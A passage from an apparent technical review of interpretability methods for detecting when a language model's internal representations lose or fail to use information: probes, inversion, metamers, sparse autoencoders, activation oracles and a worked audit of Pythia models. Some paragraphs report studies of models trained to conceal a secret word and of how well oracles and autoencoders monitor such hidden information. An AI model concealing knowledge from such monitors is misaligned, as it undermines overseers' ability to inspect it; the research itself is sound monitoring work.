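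The experiment is good evidence that truth becomes harder to read from one chosen vector when the text is damaged or translated, but much weaker evidence that the model has lost the knowledge. Unfamiliar wording apparently doesn't always make the separation collapse. Mishra and colleagues found that clinical notes had about seven times the perplexity of textbook prose, yet a probe that had not been trained on such notes still worked to some extent.

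### Finding the cause of a lower score

These experiments suggest an order in which to investigate a probe whose score has fallen.

The easiest step is to refit the probe on labelled examples from the new setting. For a fair comparison, the new probe should have as many examples as the old one, a fresh choice of layer and token, and a separate test set. If the score recovers fully, that suggests the problem was only in the old probe. But the new probe may rely on a new shortcut, so its score should also be compared with a new baseline.

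If the refitted probe still scores lower, the next step is to estimate the floor and ceiling on the new data. Suppose a probe's $R^2$ was 0.70, with a floor of 0.10 and a ceiling of 0.80. In the new setting it scores 0.45, and refitting raises this to 0.60. The new floor is still 0.10, but the new ceiling is 0.69. The shares of headroom are

$$\frac{0.70-0.10}{0.80-0.10} \approx 0.86 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.60-0.10}{0.69-0.10} \approx 0.85$$

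The outdated probe accounts for 0.15 of the total drop of 0.25. The other 0.10 is about what one would expect from less informative data, so there is no sign that the representation got worse. If the ceiling had stayed at 0.80, the share would have fallen to 0.71, which would suggest that the representation separates the cases less well, at least for this kind of probe. A stronger probe, or one that reads other layers and tokens, could then test whether the information is absent or only harder to extract.

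For many facts about the world, nobody can calculate the ceiling on how accurately truth can be judged from the text alone. A reader can tell that "Oslo is the capital of Norway" is true only by already knowing it. A rough substitute is to ask well-informed people to judge the altered statements. If they can still tell true from false, the text doesn't explain the model's failure, although the model may never have learned the fact.

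The last step is to test whether the network uses the information on the new inputs. A researcher can change the vector along the refitted probe's direction and check whether the output changes to match, as Nanda and colleagues did with Othello boards. In the meta-analysis networks, for example, the researcher could raise the heterogeneity that the probe decodes and check whether the network gives the studies more equal weights. If it doesn't, its later layers are not using the information the probe decodes, even if the probe scores well.

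When the hidden vector contains the needed information but the network relies on something else, retraining the last layer may be enough. This keeps the earlier layers fixed and fits only the final step from vector to answer, as one would fit a probe. Suppose the robot sorts blocks by colour because colour used to match shape, but its hidden vector also contains shape. Retraining the last layer on blocks whose colour and shape are unrelated teaches it to use shape. The method can't help if red cubes and red balls produce the same hidden vector.

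### Whether compression causes the failures

Compression could plausibly make distribution shift more harmful. A network that has merged two states can't separate them when the difference starts to matter, and features that share dimensions interfere more when they begin to occur together. But compression could also help. A network that discards spelling mistakes and stray commas would give a sentence with those errors nearly the same vector as the correct version, so its probes would keep working.

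The four studies in this section were designed to vary the data, not the degree of compression, so they offer only indirect evidence about the effect of compression. Among Garg's networks that had learned the task, the widest had vectors with four times as many dimensions as the narrowest, yet the error grew by a similar factor in all of them. However, even the narrowest had 32 dimensions for a task that depends on a few summary quantities, so all of them probably had enough space.

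In Haller's comparison, Llama-3.1-70B had much steeper slopes than the 8B model, even though its vectors have more dimensions. This is weak evidence against the idea that having too few dimensions causes the brittleness. But the two models also differ in many other ways, and the slopes are a poor basis for comparing them.

Whitefield and Summerfield's networks became less flexible after longer training compressed their representations. This is closer to a test, but their networks had to learn a new rule, while the probes here read an old variable from new inputs.

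To test the role of compression directly, researchers could train networks that differ only in how strongly they compress, for example in the width of one hidden layer or the weight of a reconstruction loss. They would then test each network under the same shift, with refitted probes and a known ceiling. If compression is the cause, the share of headroom should fall furthest in the networks that compress most. If all the networks kept the same share while the raw scores fell, the drop in scores would be due to the data.

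## How lost fidelity can be detected

Refitting a probe takes labelled examples, which a developer may not have once a system is in use. It would be convenient if the representation alone revealed that it had lost track of the world, but there is a limit to what anyone can learn from it. Suppose two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same representation. Any detector $D$ that reads only the representation must then treat them alike:

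$$Z(x_1) = Z(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; D(Z(x_1)) = D(Z(x_2))$$

If the block-sorting robot's encoder gives red and blue cubes the same code, no detector that reads only the code can tell them apart, however large or well trained it is.

Detecting the loss therefore requires something besides the representation. Someone who suspects that a scanner turned a 6 on an invoice into an 8 can check the paper original, which is the input, scan it on a different machine, which is a second encoder, or ask the supplier for the total, which is feedback from the world. The original won't reveal a mistake the typist made, a scanner of the same make may repeat the error, and the supplier may answer only after the payment has gone out.

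In practice the limit is less strict, because language models almost never give two prompts exactly the same vector. But noise can make a tiny difference hard to detect. In the earlier version of the robot's code where red adds only 0.001, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the best possible guess about a single ball's colour is right 52% of the time.

A monitor that sees many vectors can detect more by tracking how their distribution changes. If the share of red balls rises from 20% to 70%, the average code for balls rises by 0.0005. Over 10,000 balls, the standard error of that average is 0.0001, so the change is five times the standard error. The monitor can then detect that the mix of colours has changed, although it still can't tell which balls are red. If the encoder gave red and blue balls exactly the same code, the monitor would miss the change unless the mix of shapes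 changed too.

### Rebuilding the input

A direct way to find out what a vector has lost is to use a trained inverter to rebuild the input text or picture from it, then compare the result with the original to see which details are wrong.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained inverters on 8.8 million web passages to recover text from the vectors at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then gave the recovered text to an ordinary copy of the model and asked it factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. The model's accuracy, averaged over six kinds of question, was 0.64 when the text was recovered from the vectors at every token, the same as with the original text. Average accuracy was 0.31 when the better of the two inverters recovered the text from a single token's vector.

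The full set of vectors evidently kept the information needed to answer these questions. The lower figure is harder to interpret, because an inversion can fail either when the information is missing or when it is present but can't be recovered. The result of an inversion also doesn't show whether the model uses the detail.

Inverters can also produce correct text without recovering it from the vector. One trained on ordinary text may write "Paris" after "the capital of France is" regardless of what the vector contains. A fairer test uses details that can't be predicted from the surrounding text, such as an invoice number, or sets a detail to an unlikely value and checks whether that value appears in the rebuilt text.

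### Changing one fact at a time

Matched pairs test a single detail without an inverter. The tester writes two inputs that differ in one fact, such as an injection in the left arm or the right arm, and measures how far the vector moves. Since almost any change moves the vector a little, the distance needs a yardstick. One choice is the distance that a harmless rewording causes:

$$\text{relative movement} = \frac{\|Z(x_{\text{fact changed}}) - Z(x)\|}{\|Z(x_{\text{reworded}}) - Z(x)\|}$$

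A ratio near zero over many pairs suggests that the encoder has nearly merged the two states. A large ratio shows that the vector responds to the change, but it might be responding to the word "left" rather than to the patient's arm. Comparing the model's outputs on the same pairs helps detect unused information. If the vector moves but an answer that should change doesn't, the later layers are probably not using the difference.

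The tester has to think of the fact first. To find losses that nobody suspected, researchers reverse the procedure and search for very different inputs that the network treats alike. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image classifier that made the search exact. Every step of the network could run backwards, and 1,000 of its final numbers, the logits, decided the label. They combined two photographs as follows:

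1. Run photograph A through the network and keep its 1,000 logits.
2. Run photograph B through the network and keep all the other final numbers.
3. Join the two sets of numbers and run the network backwards to get a new image.

The new image looked like B, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as A for all 1,000 classes. The network's top label was wrong for 29.5% of test photographs, about the same as the 30.4% for ResNet-18, a standard network. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same weakness in ResNet-152, which can't run backwards, by adjusting one image until its logits approximately matched another's.

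The reversible network's full set of final numbers determined the image, so the information missing from the logits was still present in the other numbers. On a simpler task, telling apart points on two spheres with radii of 1 and 10, the network was right 100% of the time on ordinary data, but Jacobsen and colleagues could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained on the numbers that the first one ignored, didn't have this weakness. Testing on ordinary data hadn't revealed it because that data never contained such combinations of final numbers.

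A metamer is an artificial input adjusted until its activations at a chosen layer match those of a real input. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes how Feather and colleagues made metamers for more than a dozen image networks in 2023 and asked people to sort them into 16 classes. People could make some sense of metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people sorted them little better than chance. Metamers of spoken words, made from two speech-recognition networks, gave a similar result.

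Some of that noise is specific to individual networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers made to match several networks at once can look natural even at late layers. The results also depend on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search and found images much further from the original than metamers are. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these images far more often than they recognised metamers. Each search finds only some of the inputs that a network treats alike, so failing to find alarming ones is weak evidence that none exist.

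Training that reduces one form of this problem can worsen another. Of the remedies Feather and colleagues tried, adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small input changes designed to fool it, made metamers the most recognisable. But in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019), classifiers trained to resist small changes were more easily fooled by changes that altered the correct answer. Both results are plausible, since a network that learns to ignore small differences will ignore some that matter.

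### Checking whether an input is familiar

A developer without labels can still ask whether a new vector resembles those from training. A common measure is the distance from the average training vector $\mu$, scaled by how much the training vectors vary in each direction:

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records that variation. For a classifier, the test usually measures the distance to the nearest class. Density tests instead estimate how common vectors like $z$ were in training. Both kinds of test give the vector a familiarity score and raise an alarm if the score crosses a threshold.

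Suppose the robot's code is close to 1 for cubes and close to 0 for balls, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each group. A strange object with a code of 0.5 is about ten standard deviations from either group, so it sets off the alarm. But suppose the encoder detects straight edges in the outline. A cylinder lying on its side has a rectangular outline and gets a code of 0.97, which is well within the normal range for cubes, so the cylinder doesn't set off the alarm.

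This is feature collapse, in which an encoder maps unfamiliar inputs onto the vectors of familiar ones. The robot didn't learn a separate code for cylinders because its training didn't require one, so a test on the code alone can't distinguish a cylinder from a cube. In an extreme case, Jacobsen and colleagues constructed images whose logits were identical to those of a real photograph, so every density test on the logits would give the images and the photograph the same score.

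Running the test on an earlier layer or using a second encoder trained to rebuild its input can help, because either may keep the curved surface that the final code loses. These tests also raise false alarms, since a probe can still work on unfamiliar text, as Mishra and colleagues' probes partly did on clinical notes. A familiarity score doesn't show whether a particular fact is absent, inaccessible or unused, so it is best used to choose which inputs to examine more closely.

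### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who want to know which features a vector contains, without choosing a variable in advance, often use a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites the vector $z$ as a long list of feature strengths $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e z + b_e), \qquad \hat{z} = W_d f + b_d$$

In a standard version, training minimises

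$$\|z - \hat{z}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding of the vector, and the second keeps most features switched off. The list has many more entries than the vector has dimensions, so it suits features in superposition. People or another language model then examine the inputs that switch a feature on and label it, for example, as "written in French".

If the autoencoder has a feature that is reliably active when a fact is true, the fact is accessible. If it has no such feature, the fact may still be in the representation, because the autoencoder is itself a lossy code. For example, the robot's code with the faint signal for colour contains both shape and colour, but leaving out colour adds only a millionth as much squared error as leaving out shape, so the autoencoder would keep shape and omit colour.

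The residual, $z - \hat{z}$, is the part of the original vector that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear map from the original vector could predict about half of the residual and over 90% of the variation in its length. The errors are therefore far from random, and a developer can predict which vectors an autoencoder will rebuild badly. Larger autoencoders mostly had trouble with the same passages as smaller ones, so increasing size alone may not remove the errors.

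The training text also affects what goes missing. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B with ones trained only on clinical text. The clinical ones left a smaller residual, with less of the linear structure that an autoencoder's features could in principle capture. A medical fact missing from a general-purpose autoencoder's features may therefore still be in the original vector. To check, one can train the same kind of probe on the original vector, the rebuilt vector and the residual. If the fact can be decoded from the original but not from the rebuilt vector, the autoencoder lost it.

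### Descriptions in words

Newer tools feed a vector from one language model into a second, which describes in English what the vector represents or answers questions about it. The output is easy to read but hard to check, so the most important tests are those where researchers already know the answer.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained on about a million examples to answer questions about another model's vectors. The researchers tested these oracles on models that others had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. But on one of the three kinds of secret they tested, a method that only prompted the model did better than the oracle.

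A correct answer may come from the describing model's own knowledge rather than from the vector. Li and colleagues tested for this by training a target model on facts about invented people, which the describing model had never seen. They then asked for six attributes, such as a person's country and favourite food. Both methods they tested scored 0.00 on all six. In a later experiment with a similar dataset, the describing model had learned the facts and the target had not. One of the methods scored between 0.12 and 0.45, although the target's vectors couldn't have contained the answers. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Even so, the control shows that a description can be fluent and correct without revealing anything about the vector.

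Training can also make an oracle miss information. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on the vectors of models with a secret word, expecting each oracle to become a specialist in its own model. With the most cooperative models, an oracle trained on an ordinary model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on a model with a different secret and only 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret. Linear probes could still read the word inside the oracle that failed to name it, so an oracle's failure to report information is poor evidence that the information is absent.

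Natural language autoencoders don't need question-and-answer data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes a description of a vector and another rebuilds the vector from the description alone. The researchers train both models to make the rebuilt vector match the original. On three Claude models, the rebuilt vectors explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this figure doesn't measure whether the claims in the descriptions are true.

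Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured both on four published autoencoders for open models. A reader who saw only the description could answer 79% to 86% of classification questions about the source text. Yet the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description offered "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell" instead. The description had correctly picked up that the text was about a real name. (A claim without support in the text isn't always false of the vector, because a model may infer things that the text doesn't state.)

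The same gap appears when the task is to choose between descriptions. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used one autoencoder's rebuilding model to choose which of two descriptions belonged to a vector. The model picked the vector's own description over another vector's in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim falsified, it picked the unaltered version 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points, 35 cases), which is too close to chance to count as success. Denamganaï assumed that the unaltered descriptions were true, but such descriptions contain many false claims, so some of them may have been false as well.

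The most encouraging results are for broad properties of a text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) took texts with known authors and removed those that gave away the answer. They then asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for the author's age group, native language or historical period, wording the question 32 ways. For almost every wording, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own vectors than from the text itself. The vectors evidently held information that the model didn't use when asked directly. With longer training, accuracy on historical period rose early and then fell, even though the rebuilt vectors kept improving.

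These results support using verbal descriptions to suggest what to test next. A probe or matched pair can then check the particular claim.

### When the probe and the output disagree

Developers can also use a probe to flag possible errors while a model is running, by comparing the probe's reading with the model's output. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested this in *Legible Failures* on 16 open language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt listed eight pairs of a noun and an action word, such as "baker: paint". After 64 random tokens, the prompt repeated one of the nouns, and the model had to give the action word paired with it. The pairs were new in every trial, so the model couldn't have learned the answer in training.

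They split the 600 trials in each run into three equal parts, one to fit a linear probe, one to choose a layer and one to test the result. On trials that the models got wrong, the probes were right about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing at random among the eight listed words. The average covers 14 models because the other two made too few mistakes to measure.

The alarm combines the probe's confidence $p$ with whether the probe and the model agree:

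$$c = \begin{cases} +p & \text{if they give the same word} \\ -p & \text{if they give different words} \end{cases}$$

A strongly negative $c$ suggests a mistake. The comparison is necessary because the probe's confidence alone was no better than the model's own confidence at separating right from wrong answers. The combined score raised the AUC by 0.079 over the model's confidence. It had no clear advantage over entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities across the possible answers and needs no probe (the difference in AUC was 0.025, 95% interval −0.025 to 0.078).

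Ravulapalli and colleagues then froze the probes and changed the task by using unfamiliar words, a different kind of filler text or a different amount of it. Across six models, the probes' average advantage over the model's own confidence fell from 0.120 without a shift to 0.100 under these shifts. When two shifts were combined, the probes kept their advantage on five models but did worse than the model's confidence on the sixth. The paper reports no comparison with entropy under shift, so it is uncertain how much of the benefit requires a probe.

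When the probe and the output disagree, the probe's answer can also serve as a correction. Let $\mu_c$ be the average vector for the word the probe reads and $\mu_e$ the average for the word the model was about to give. The repair moves the vector $h$ from one towards the other:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\mu_c - \mu_e}{\|\mu_c - \mu_e\|}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the vector moves by half its own length. On a version of the task with six pairs and 256 tokens of filler, this move raised accuracy on all eight models tested, by 0.007 to 0.430, with an average of 0.168. Moves of the same size in random directions repaired only 2% to 18% of the mistakes. However, a wrong reading can spoil a correct answer. Depending on the model, between 3% and 36% of the answers that had been right became wrong.

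This method catches unused information and misses the rest. If the probe can't read the fact, its disagreement with the output means nothing.

### A worked audit

The same experiments supply enough data to audit one variable in Pythia-1.4B, a 24-layer model. The variable is the action word that the prompt pairs with the named noun. The audit measures accuracy on the prompts with eight pairs and 64 random tokens. Pythia-410M, a smaller model from the same family, is a useful contrast.

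The floor is 0.125, since a reader who ignores the pairing can only guess among the eight listed words. The ceiling is 1, because the prompt states the answer.

| Test | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's own answers | 0.259 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy of the probe when the model is wrong | 0.639 | 0.077 |
| Accuracy of the probe when only the named noun changes | 0.714 | 0.109 |
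| Change in AUC from using disagreement instead of the model's confidence | +0.269 | −0.053 |

The first test for lost fidelity is to check the model's own answers. Pythia-1.4B answers correctly 25.9% of the time, so a test set of 200 trials contains about 148 mistakes. Its answers recover only 15% of the gap between floor and ceiling. This could mean that the pairing never reached the vector at the last token, or that it did and the model failed to use it.

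The probe's results favour the second explanation. The probe finds the right word in about 95 of the 148 mistakes when it reads a layer near the middle of the network. Some of these will be lucky guesses, so the share it actually detects is lower. If it picks one of the eight words at random whenever it can't detect the right one, it detects the right word in about 59% of the mistakes.

The probe might instead be reading something simpler, such as the last word on the list. The third row gives the result of a test for this, using matched prompts that keep the list fixed and name each noun in turn. The probe scores 0.714, while one that ignored the noun would score 0.125. That is 67% of the way from 0.125 to a perfect score of 1, so the probe reads the pairing itself.

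Moving the vector towards the probe's reading tests whether the output can respond to this information. On the version with six pairs, this raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 0.323 to 0.752, correcting 67% of the mistakes and preserving 93% of the correct answers. A random move corrected 8% of the mistakes. Moving the vector towards the true word instead corrected 94%, so the later layers can use a signal at this point in the network. However, the move is large, and doesn't explain why the weaker signal already in the model goes unused. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the output becomes less sensitive to the pairing on the trials that go wrong, and found no such drop.

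In roughly six out of ten of Pythia-1.4B's mistakes, the pairing is present and accessible, but the model doesn't use it. In the rest, the pairing may be absent from the last token's vector or encoded in a form that a linear probe can't read. The next step would be to try a nonlinear probe, with a control for what the probe could learn by itself.

The audit of Pythia-410M stops earlier. The probe does no better than the floor in either test, so there is no sign of the pairing in linear form, and an alarm based on disagreement performs worse than one based on the model's own confidence. The prompt still contains the answer, and the pairing may exist in the vectors at earlier tokens without reaching the last token, so probing those vectors is a sensible next step.

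Even for the larger model, the result applies only to pairs that stay fixed. When a later instruction in the prompt changed a pair, the probe's accuracy on Pythia-1.4B's mistakes was 0.307, which Ravulapalli and colleagues describe as close to the floor for that task. A developer whose system must track changing facts would need to repeat the audit on prompts where the facts change.
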